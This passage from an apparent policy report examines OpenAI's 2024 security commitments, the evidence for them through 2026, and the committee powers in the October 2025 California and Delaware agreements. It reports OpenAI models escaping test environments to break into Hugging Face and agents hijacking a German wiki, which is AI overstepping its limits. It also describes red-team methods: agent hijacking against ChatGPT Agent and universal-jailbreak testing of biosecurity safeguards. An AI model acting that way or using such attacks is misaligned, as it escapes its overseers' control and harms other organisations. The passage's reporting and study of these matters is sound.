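Hiring also has to outpace departures. Respondents most often said that people usually stay in these jobs for three to five years, and at that rate a team of ten loses two or three members a year. A company could hire several analysts, truthfully announce additional staffing, and still have the same number of people working at night as before.

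Round-the-clock cover was a modest goal in itself, since 79 percent of security operations centers in the 2025 survey had it. OpenAI evidently had it too, because the company wrote of staff to "deepen" its existing teams. This could mean a second analyst on the night shift, more senior people at weekends, or a separate group of threat hunters. Each option would improve security in a different way and require a different number of hires.

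#### Authority to act

A large team is of little use if its analysts cannot act on what they find. Both MITRE guides recommend a written charter, signed by the organization's executives, that sets out what the team may do. In the earlier handbook, this includes acting against user accounts and systems involved in an incident, with a manager's approval, and reporting outside the team's own chain of command when necessary, for example to the chief information officer or the chief executive.

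That route works for nearly every case. It fails when the unusual download comes from the chief executive's account, or when an executive has told the team not to look into something. A board committee is the natural recipient for such a report. Directors could hear analysts' concerns through the committee's promised contact with the security team, but OpenAI did not mention any right for analysts to bring a particular incident to the committee.

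### Research and product infrastructure

The promise of "continued investment in ongoing initiatives" is the vaguest of the four, because it commits OpenAI only to keep spending money on existing work. The research and product infrastructure also have different weaknesses. OpenAI can cut its training computers off from most of the internet, as it said in June that it did. The computers that run ChatGPT cannot be isolated in the same way because they have to answer hundreds of millions of people, and they handle users' conversations as well as models.

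OpenAI may have been thinking of a program it had proposed that spring. In OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), dated May 3, the company called for six new security measures, and these are probably the basis for its claim in September to be "a leader in defining the security measures" that advanced AI needs. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* lists them:

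- trusted computing for AI chips
- isolation of networks and of customers from each other
- better security in data centers
- audit and compliance programs made for AI
- the use of AI for cyber defense
- resilience and continuing security research

Trusted computing is the most novel of these. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before using them, and someone who controls the machine may be able to copy them then. Trusted computing aims to protect them inside the chip as well. If it worked well enough, it would also help reduce the risk from administrators, who could run a machine without being able to read what was on it.

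The audit programs would have been more useful to anyone checking OpenAI's progress. In its June post, OpenAI said it was exploring compliance standards for its research environment, and that protecting model weights was unusual enough to require custom controls alongside the existing standards. The September announcement does not mention a published standard, which would have given an outside auditor something to test against.

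### How an ISAC works

ISACs began with a US presidential directive of May 1998, after which the government asked each critical industry to set up an organization to share information about threats and weaknesses. According to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, most are nonprofits and operate day and night. A company that discovers an attack reports it to its ISAC. Analysts there compare it with other reports and warn members, who can then look for the same attacker in their own systems.

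The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) has served banks and other financial firms since 1999. It has members in more than 70 countries, and its board comes from the member firms. Its alerts describe the threat and its severity and list recommended solutions. The center does not attribute information to a member without that member's permission.

Members also control who can see the information they share. In FS-ISAC's version of the Traffic Light Protocol, a common labeling system, the sender marks each item with a color. Only recipients the sender names may see red information. Recipients may pass amber information to colleagues who need it and to certain contractors, and green information to other members and trusted partners. White information may be shared with anyone.

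An AI ISAC could be useful in the same way. If a foreign intelligence service sent fake job offers to one developer's researchers to get into their computers, it would probably target other developers next, and the ISAC could warn them the same day. After a hacker broke into its systems in 2023, OpenAI could have used an ISAC to tell other developers how the hacker got in without making the break-in public.

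It might not have done so. Banks can report anonymously because there are thousands of them. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a description of an attack on one might identify it to the others, all of which are competitors. Companies also worry about legal consequences. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, Errol Weiss, the health industry center's chief security officer, said that the government must deal with the legal exposure that keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents. Weiss was talking about a government forum that had dropped its predecessor's liability protections, but AI developers would have the same worry.

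An ISAC would also do little for public oversight, because its members keep most of what they share confidential. OpenAI's directors would learn of a warning only if the company's security staff passed it on.

OpenAI worded this measure even more cautiously than the others, saying it was "carefully evaluating the development of" a center, which is far short of founding or joining one. President Trump's AI Action Plan later called for an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security and two other offices, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, an official at the government's cybersecurity agency still described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

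That July the White House announced a group with a somewhat different purpose. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that AI developers and providers of essential services will share the weaknesses that advanced AI finds in software and coordinate their responses. The group's main concern is attacks on banks, hospitals and power networks, whereas OpenAI had proposed a center to protect the AI companies themselves.

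### What the wording commits OpenAI to

OpenAI introduced all of the committee's recommendations as ones "which we are adopting", but in the security passage it said only that it was "pursuing" the measures, which a company can do for years without completing them. Adding one analyst and restricting access to one more folder would have been enough to make that statement true. The announcement does not give a starting point, target, deadline or test for any of the security measures, all of which would be needed to judge whether OpenAI had carried them out.

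More precise wording was possible. The right-hand column of this table is invented, and the particular numbers don't matter.

| Measure | OpenAI's wording | A promise that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Information segmentation | "expanded" | Halve the number of people who can reach unreleased weights within six months |
| Security operations | "additional staffing" | Keep at least three analysts on every shift from March 2025 |
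| Infrastructure | "continued investment" | Pass an outside test against a published standard by the end of 2025 |
| ISAC | "carefully evaluating" | Decide by December whether to found one, and announce the decision |

Nobody should expect a company to publish the details of its defenses, because attackers could use them. They could exploit knowing how many analysts work on a Sunday night, which projects still have loose permissions, and what kind of activity sets off an alarm. If the company published a deadline for fixing a weakness, attackers would also know how long the weakness was expected to last.

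A second reason for caution is that public targets can distort security work. MITRE warns that a security team that measures the wrong things can waste its time or even adopt harmful practices. A company that had promised to halve the number of people with access to model weights might do so by removing those who rarely used their access, while leaving the riskiest accounts in place.

These arguments justify much of what OpenAI left out, but not all of it. In June the company had disclosed its cloud provider, its access software and its rule on multiple approvals, but not its detection methods, so it evidently thought it could publish that much safely. The September passage is far less specific than the June post, although it was supposed to present the results of a three-month review. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that an outside firm would check the segmentation within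 a year.

OpenAI could also have named an overall security goal without describing any specific defense. RAND's work on model weights, published the same month the committee was formed, grades security by the kind of attacker it can stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later did the same for research methods. Their first two levels mostly extend common business practice, while the third adds formal classification and compartmentalization, controls on insider risk, and network separation. A developer could tell the public a lot by saying it is aiming for the third level, without revealing much to an intruder. OpenAI had come close to naming such a goal in its May 2024 statement, which mentioned resisting "sophisticated state actor attacks". In September it instead promised a "risk-based approach" and did not mention state attackers.

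The committee's unpublished recommendations to the full board could well have included figures and dates. If so, the committee could hold the company to them, but the public had to trust it to do so. If the private version was as loose as the public one, the committee, like the public, had little to check. Outsiders could not tell in September 2024 which was true, and they have no baseline or target to compare with the company's later disclosures.

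### What OpenAI left out

The September passage does not mention several common protections against insiders. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lists some of them separately, including an insider threat program and "dual authorization", which requires two people to approve an action. RAND had recommended that AI developers set up insider threat programs and have outside teams simulate attacks.

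OpenAI may have had protections that the recommendations omit. It said in 2023 that it was investing in safeguards against insiders, and it described outside attack tests in June 2024. The committee may have found these satisfactory and concentrated on what needed work. But the June post does not provide the missing information for two of the omitted items.

OpenAI required more than one approval before someone could access the storage that held model weights, and before infrastructure code went into use. It did not say who the approvers were, or whether an employee who already had access needed a second person's agreement to copy the weights somewhere else. A second approval adds little if both approvers work for the executive who is asking for access.

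The other is a record of what executives themselves do. In June, OpenAI named "auditability" among the goals of its access system, which implies that the system keeps some records. The company did not say whether those records cover senior management or who would read them. A log of executives' usage has limited value unless it goes to someone who does not work for them, and OpenAI's directors were the obvious candidates.

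The passage also does not distinguish between people and AI models. Segmentation can restrict both, and the June post's list of approved internet addresses applied to programs in the research environment. In 2024, most discussion of insiders still concerned employees. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A committee reviewing access inside OpenAI now has to consider the models' access as well as that of employees.

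## September 2024 to June 2026: what OpenAI did about the recommendations

OpenAI set no baseline or deadline for the security measures it announced in September 2024, so outsiders have to judge from scattered evidence whether it carried them out. That evidence comes from the company, unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and new employees announcing their jobs.

### Information segmentation

OpenAI came closest to publishing a progress report in February 2025, when it reviewed its promises to governments ahead of an AI summit in Paris. It wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* that it was "implementing strict access controls", running a bug bounty program, and having both staff and hired outsiders try to break in, all to protect training environments and valuable research secrets. It also mentioned significant investments in safeguards against insiders.

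Very little of this was new. For details, OpenAI linked to posts from May and June 2024, before the committee had finished its review, and it had already claimed in 2023 to be investing in insider safeguards. The update mentions compartmentalization once, as a way to limit who can access a dangerous model, and mentions the committee only as the body that can delay a release. It does not report progress on the committee's security recommendations, though it was an obvious place to do so.

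In July 2025, the Financial Times cited several unnamed people close to OpenAI as saying that the company had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The Decoder, summarizing the same article, added that employees could work only on projects for which they had clearance, a practice known as "information tenting". When the o1 model was new, for example, only colleagues with access to the project could discuss it. Internal systems stayed offline unless someone approved an internet connection, and OpenAI introduced biometric checks and stricter rules for entering data centers. OpenAI denied that a specific breach had prompted the changes. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company was "investing heavily" in security and privacy, according to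 City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

If the article was right, OpenAI did much of what the committee had recommended on segmentation, but it is harder to show that it did so because of the committee. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, the effort began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. The o1 example is also too early to be a result of the recommendations, because the committee had already reviewed o1's safety assessment when OpenAI announced them. The tent around that project was probably in place before then. Perhaps the committee saw tenting work on one project and wanted more of it, which would fit OpenAI's word "expanded", but that is a guess.

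The DeepSeek episode is an odd reason for OpenAI to tighten internal access, because DeepSeek allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anyone with a customer account can collect answers from ChatGPT, and restricting OpenAI's employees would not prevent that. More likely, the episode convinced OpenAI's leaders that Chinese competitors were closer than they had thought and had more to gain from stealing what ChatGPT's answers don't reveal.

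AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (November 2026) gave a less flattering account. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone who could read the code could therefore see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The five also said that OpenAI had in the past kept much of its research documentation on the code-storage service GitHub and the messaging service Slack.

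OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work was in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository did not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models, or the model weights. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The article gives few dates, and some of the complaints date from before ChatGPT's release in 2022, so part of it may describe OpenAI before the committee existed.

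The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI put tents around its most secret projects and left most of its code open to most engineers. That would be a sensible start, though it would protect research methods less than model weights. The shared repository used to be somewhat protected by being so large and confusing, AsiaOne noted, but AI agents can now search through that much material. An intruder could also still reach it after the period covered here. Plumb (2026) reported in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that researchers from the security startup Hacktron had reached it in less than 72 hours through employees' ChatGPT accounts.

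Segmentation slows researchers down, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to segment only partially. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". DePue was writing about the whole industry, not about a particular decision at OpenAI.

### Security staff

In October 2024, soon after the recommendations, Dane Stuckey joined OpenAI as chief information security officer. SecurityWeek reported that he would work alongside Matt Knight, the head of security, who had sat on the original committee.

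Knight later became vice president of security products, according to Fordham University's *Fireside Chat*, which describes him as OpenAI's former security chief. He announced his resignation on January 26, 2026. Storyboard18's report on the resignation called him chief information security officer, but that title was probably out of date, given Stuckey's appointment and the Fordham description. Knight had been OpenAI's first security hire, in 2020, and was the only person who had both run the company's defenses and helped the committee review them.

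The next prominent appointment came in June 2026, when Clint Gibler, who writes the popular security newsletter tl;dr sec, announced in *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security* that he had joined OpenAI "to lead their Cyber efforts". Mike Aiello, a former chief information security officer at Goldman Sachs, joined with him. Gibler described work on securing the world's software rather than OpenAI's own systems. He wrote that his new colleagues felt a moral responsibility to do this, and that OpenAI had already spent millions on protecting open-source projects and critical infrastructure.

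Other jobs with "cybersecurity" in the title have even less to do with around-the-clock security operations. In an undated advertisement, OpenAI sought someone to lead its cybersecurity sales ("go-to-market") organization, hire specialist salespeople and help customers use AI securely.

People in such jobs may help OpenAI's own defenses indirectly, for instance by building tools that its analysts use. But OpenAI had promised more staff for the teams that watch its systems around the clock. Only Stuckey's appointment is clearly connected to that promise, and it does not show whether the number of analysts rose.

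OpenAI's security effort appears to have still been too small in mid-2026. In August, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's unnamed sources. Moving so many people from other work suggests that OpenAI thought its existing effort was inadequate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's own technical report, that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments. More analysts would not have helped unless someone acted on what they saw.

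### Infrastructure and outside tests

OpenAI had also promised "continued investment" in protecting its research and product infrastructure. The offline systems and stricter data-center entry that the Financial Times described are evidence of this for research. For products, the best evidence is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025), which describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both appeared in the 2024 recommendations under earlier names.

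CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites on a customer's behalf. OpenAI gave the testers early access to learn how the system was built, and they attacked the released version in July 2025. They found two new vulnerabilities, which at first looked useless because of the product's other protections. The testers then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions that the AI follows as if they came from its user, and this worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them.

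The British institute worked on a different problem, the safeguards that prevent people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons. From May to August 2025, its testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", meaning methods that reliably get around the safeguards whatever the question. OpenAI gave them unusual access, including:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the models without some of the usual restrictions
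- the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations
- the option to switch off certain protections and test the others separately

The testers and OpenAI's staff met roughly once a week. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and the testers attacked them again. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described configuration faults in OpenAI's products that let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system. By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It was still possible to find a universal jailbreak, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings.

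This is stronger evidence than a promise of investment, because people outside the company found specific faults and OpenAI described what it did about them. The evidence is still limited because OpenAI wrote the account, took part voluntarily and decided what to publish. OpenAI had also signed its agreement with the US institute on August 29, 2024, before it announced the committee's recommendations, so the committee cannot take full credit for the partnership.

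The tests examined what an attacker could do to OpenAI's customers, or what a malicious customer could do with OpenAI's models. They did not cover whether an employee could copy model weights, or how far an intruder with a stolen password could get. OpenAI wrote in its February 2025 update that it commissioned external penetration tests, which might answer these questions, but it gave no results. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that the security company Cathedral would help test OpenAI's own systems.

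### The threat-sharing center

OpenAI had committed only to evaluating an ISAC for AI companies. The government's version was still under discussion in February 2026, according to Nextgov. Several other arrangements served some of the same purposes.

In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government and civilian networks, released the first of them, a playbook of voluntary procedures for sharing information about AI security among companies, government agencies and foreign partners (CISA, 2025). A playbook can list whom a company should call, but it does not provide analysts to compare reports from different companies.

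OpenAI also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it had set up in 2023 with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities specific to advanced AI. This is probably the existing arrangement closest to the information-sharing center OpenAI had in mind, since the members are the companies whose model weights thieves would target.

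President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC in July 2025. IT-ISAC, the existing center for the information technology industry, was wary of the idea and titled its response *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Its suggestion is reasonable, though the center has an interest in keeping its role. Spies seeking an AI developer's secrets use fake emails and software flaws, as they do against any technology company, and the existing centers have analysts who know those methods. A separate center makes more sense for attacks aimed at something only AI developers have, such as model weights.

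The government's later efforts focused more on other industries than on AI developers. The coordination group that the White House announced in July 2026 carried out a June order from Trump, according to Allwork.Space's *U.S. Forms AI Cybersecurity Alliance To Protect Critical Infrastructure From Emerging Threats* (2026). In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot project with OpenAI and the ISAC for state and local governments. OpenAI's role is to help other organizations defend themselves with AI.

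Even that wider effort was unsettled at the end of 2026. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA had no visible part in Trump's AI task force, and that experts thought its absence could hamper work with critical infrastructure operators. On November 12 the task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies some legal protection when they share information about threats, was also close to expiring. Without it, an AI developer's lawyers would have another reason to advise against telling competitors about a break-in.

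### Security incidents before July 2026

In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had tried to break into its employees' computers earlier that year. The group posed as ChatGPT users and emailed employees asking for customer support. The attachments contained malware that could have taken screenshots and stolen data. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed were targets and found that existing controls had stopped the attack.

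The security team deserves credit for this result, but the recommendations do not, because the controls that worked were already in place. OpenAI was also willing to publicize an attack on itself, but companies have an obvious reason to be more open about attacks that fail than about those that succeed, and OpenAI had kept quiet about the successful intrusion of 2023.

In November 2025, OpenAI told customers that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, a supplier that analyzed visits to OpenAI's website for software developers. The data included developers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI said the attacker had not obtained conversations, passwords, payment details or the keys that give developers access to its models. It stopped using Mixpanel and began a wider review of its suppliers' security.

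Names and email addresses are much less sensitive than conversations, though they are useful to someone writing fake emails like SweetSpecter's. Controls on OpenAI's own employees could not protect data it had already sent elsewhere. The principle behind segmentation still applies to suppliers, because a company can measure website use without giving the analytics firm its users' names.

The last incident involved OpenAI's own models. Nolan (2026) reported in September 2026 that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier that year, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. In June 2024 OpenAI had said that programs in its research environment could connect only to approved internet addresses. Either the agents were running in that environment and the restriction did not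 stop them from reaching the wiki, or OpenAI was running capable agents outside one of its main protections.

### The evidence for each measure

The evidence is most detailed for outside testing and thinnest for the staffing of security operations.

| Measure | Public evidence | Source | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information segmentation | Clearance for individual projects; separate repositories for sensitive work; most code in one shared repository | Unnamed people quoted by the Financial Times and AsiaOne; OpenAI's reply to the latter | How many people can reach model weights or research methods, and whether the committee prompted any of the changes |
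| Security operations staff | A new chief information security officer in October 2024 | SecurityWeek | Whether the appointment led to more analysts on each shift |
| Research and product infrastructure | Offline systems and stricter data-center entry; vulnerabilities fixed in ChatGPT Agent | Unnamed people quoted by the Financial Times; OpenAI | How much of this work was new, and how well it protects model weights |
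| ISAC | Talks about a government center; other sharing arrangements | Nextgov; CISA; the Frontier Model Forum | What OpenAI concluded from its evaluation |
| Outside testing | Tests of ChatGPT Agent and of safeguards against biological misuse | OpenAI, describing work by the US and UK institutes | What external penetration tests found about access inside the company |

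## October 2025: the powers written into the agreements with California and Delaware

Until October 2025, OpenAI's board could have taken away the committee's powers without consulting anyone outside the company. OpenAI restructured its business that month, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object only after OpenAI made written commitments, several of them about the committee.

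### The restructuring

OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-profit business with a company that could raise money more easily and eventually sell shares to the public. In December 2024 it proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would carry out charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

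The attorneys general had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because a charity controls the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that operate in the state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the intended beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings began a review in October 2024, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control.

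OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, a stake worth $130 billion. Microsoft's stake was roughly 27 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The nonprofit's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and also lets it remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors only by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

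### The clauses on the committee

OpenAI's commitments are in two documents, a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, has 28 numbered paragraphs, of which 8 to 11, 13 and 14 are the most important for the committee.

#### Paragraph 8: only the mission counts

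The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains that directors of a public benefit corporation must consider interests besides those of shareholders, but can normally decide how much weight to give each. Under paragraph 8, OpenAI's company directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it applies to the directors even if no one cites the memorandum.

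If the committee held back a model for two months and customers moved to a competitor, a director could not properly cite the lost sales as a reason to release it. But the director could argue that OpenAI needs revenue to build AGI safely, so the delay harms the mission. OpenAI created its for-profit business in 2019 for much the same reason. Paragraph 8 does not rule out that argument, and nobody outside the meeting could tell whether the director was thinking about the mission or the share price. Not For Private Gain expressed hope that the attorneys general would require the committee to document its reasons for important decisions, which would at least leave a record to check.

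The nonprofit has its own financial interest in the company. It holds shares and a warrant for more, which it can use if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this could bias the committee toward releasing models quickly. Because the nonprofit is a stockholder, company directors deciding on safety or security would have to disregard the warrant as well, though they would still know about it.

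In July 2026, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two members of a coalition critical of the restructuring, pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the company's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions". Paragraph 8 partly addresses this by counting everything the committee's members do in that role as a safety and security issue. If the committee acts on something, company directors cannot avoid the mission-only rule by calling it a business matter. But the paragraph doesn't settle what the committee is allowed to act on.

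#### Paragraph 9: the board consent and the approval right

Under paragraph 9, the committee stays in the nonprofit and keeps the authority that the nonprofit's board gave it on September 15, 2024, by unanimous written consent, a resolution that all directors sign instead of voting at a meeting. The memorandum quotes only one power from the consent, which is to oversee and review the safety and security processes and practices of the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates", such as the company, "with respect to model development and deployment". There may be other powers, because the quotation follows the word "including".

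The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. The power in the consent covers only affiliates that the nonprofit controls. If the nonprofit's board decided to give up its Class N shares, as it can, the company might no longer be a controlled affiliate, and the contract could be the committee's only remaining source of authority over it.

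The approval right has to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" (the restructuring). Outsiders know little about that practice, and most of what OpenAI had announced about it concerned releases. If the committee had only ever approved releases, the company could argue that the right covers only releases.

An approval right also works better against some security problems than others. The committee can stop a product launch by withholding its agreement. But much of what goes wrong in security is neglect, such as leaving old permissions in place or hiring too few analysts for the night shift, and in these cases the company makes no request that the committee could refuse.

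#### Paragraph 10: the chair's access to information

The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. Zico Kolter was the chair when the restructuring took effect. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, noted that Kolter and Bonta are the only people named in the agreement.

Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, without a vote. He can therefore hear the directors discuss a budget or a deadline before they make a decision that affects security. He also receives everything the directors regularly get, and anything else they get about AI safety and security. The committees whose meetings he may attend include a new Audit & Risk Committee, which OpenAI promised in paragraph 16. Such committees often deal with cybersecurity, and the memorandum does not explain how this one would divide the work with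 the Safety and Security Committee.

Kolter's rights depend on what the company's directors receive. If executives tell them nothing about a break-in, he has no right under paragraph 10 to hear about it. He also has no right to inspect access logs, question employees or order an outside test. Former directors complained that they had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, even though they had full board seats and votes.

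The memorandum bars only the committee's chair from the company's board. It does not include OpenAI's best-known reform of 2024, the removal of executives from the committee, so Altman could in theory rejoin in a seat other than the chair's. The unpublished consent may prevent this.

#### Paragraph 11: mitigations and halted releases

Paragraph 11 gives the committee its strongest power. The committee can "require mitigation measures", up to and including halting the release of a model or AI system, even if "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Those thresholds are probably the ones in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards a model needs.

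This clause is especially useful for security. Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do in users' hands, so a model with modest abilities could pass even if its weights were easy to steal. The committee can intervene without first proving that anyone miscalculated a score.

Kolter described the power more mildly. He told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and that the agreements largely confirmed the authority it already had. A request is weaker than a requirement, but he may just have been speaking politely, since OpenAI would find it hard to refuse a request from a committee that can order a delay.

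The nonprofit must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for such a change, although it requires at least 21 days for a change of control of the company. The attorney general has no veto under the memorandum, but if the notice came early enough, Bonta's office could object or go to court before the change took effect.

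#### Paragraphs 13 and 14: resources and a second outside director

The nonprofit had a single employee in 2024, so the committee had almost nobody to check what managers told it. Under paragraph 13, the company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, services and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent.

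On paper, this would solve most of the committee's staffing problem. But the decision belongs to the nonprofit's full board, not to the committee, and every director except Kolter also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, so nearly the same people would be asking for the help and paying for it. Borrowed staff would also be less independent than an outside security firm, because a company engineer who investigated the company's access controls for the committee would then go back to work for the managers who run them. The clause might cover paying for an outside firm, but the memorandum does not mention it.

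Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met that deadline in September 2026 with a new director, Paul Christiano. The clause doesn't require the second director to join the committee, but OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would.

### How Delaware's statement differs

The two agreements have nearly identical terms on the committee. Not For Private Gain compared them paragraph by paragraph and found counterparts in Delaware's statement to all six clauses above. Delaware's paragraph 6 contains the mission-only rule, for example, and its paragraph 9 contains the power to require mitigations. California added some local terms, such as a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state.

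In its summary, the Delaware Department of Justice called the committee "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues", so OpenAI would find it hard to claim later that the state expected only advice. The summary omits the approval-right contract and the 2024 consent. Jennings's office is also to get advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". That might include replacing several committee members, whereas the California notice covers only changes to the committee's authority.

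The California clause and Delaware's summary also differ slightly on the second outside director. The California clause calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that a sitting director had to leave the company's board. According to Delaware's summary, the nonprofit needed two such directors within a year, including the chair, and could presumably recruit one.

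### What had changed since September 2024

OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay releases "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the four members could act alone. OpenAI (2025) omitted that phrase when it described the power in February 2025, and paragraph 11 gives the power to the committee without mentioning the full board. The committee can therefore probably halt a release by itself, unless the consent contains a condition that OpenAI has not disclosed.

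| | OpenAI's announcement, September 2024 | California memorandum, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Delay "along with the full board" | Halt, even if the model is within the risk thresholds |
| Other orders | None described | "Mitigation measures", without a definition |
| Information | Briefings from company leadership; contact with safety and security teams | The chair attends company board meetings and receives the directors' information |
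| Help from the company | None described | Staff and services at no cost, if the nonprofit reasonably needs them |
| Changing the committee's powers | OpenAI could do it alone | OpenAI must tell California in advance |

The memorandum does not include the 2024 arrangements for briefings and staff contact, so OpenAI could stop them without obviously breaking its agreement with California, unless the consent or the contract includes them.

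Most of the new protection is legal. Paragraph 11 begins by describing the committee's authority as something it already "has and will continue to have," but a state official can now hold OpenAI to a signed document.

The board can still weaken the committee indirectly. It appoints the members, and apart from the rule about the chair, the memorandum does not restrict whom the board can choose or replace. If the board disliked a decision, it could replace the members with more agreeable people without changing the committee's powers.

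### Unpublished documents and enforcement

Three of the documents that determine the committee's powers are not public: the consent of September 2024, the contract with the approval right, and the agreement on staff and services. In November 2025 and again in September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the consent. In 2026 it also wrote that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the approval right, including whether the right was still in place.

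Publishing the contract seems unlikely to expose the details of its defenses that OpenAI has good reason to keep secret, because an intruder would learn nothing useful from knowing which decisions need a committee's approval. If the contract mentions sensitive systems, OpenAI could black those parts out. The California attorney general should have a full copy, because paragraph 9 requires OpenAI to supply the contract and any material amendments promptly.

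Bonta's office is also the most obvious enforcer. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum sets no fines, so the state would have to ask a judge for an order. OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone, because both sides must agree in writing, but a future attorney general could agree to end it.

Only the nonprofit and the attorney general are parties to the memorandum. If the company ignored the committee, California could demand that the nonprofit enforce its contract, and the nonprofit would have to act against a company run by nearly the same directors. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, part of the business, even signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf.

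The attorneys general also have their usual powers over charities. Not For Private Gain argued that they could step in if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, because its members would be breaching their duty to the mission. An attorney general would first have to find out why the members had approved the release.

Employees and customers probably cannot sue under the memorandum, since its terms apply only to the parties. Elon Musk's lawsuit, a private attempt to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, failed. Public officials will therefore probably remain the main outside check. Bonta's office appears to be using its powers to some extent. Aguilar and Bracy wrote that the office, responding to their records request, confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but they gave no details of its subject.

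### Four cases

OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the committee's role as covering "the safety and security practices of all of OpenAI". The power quoted in the memorandum is narrower because it is limited to "model development and deployment". Four hypothetical cases show where the difference could matter.

#### A release with poorly protected weights

OpenAI plans to launch a model next week. The model has passed its safety tests, but 300 employees can copy its weights.

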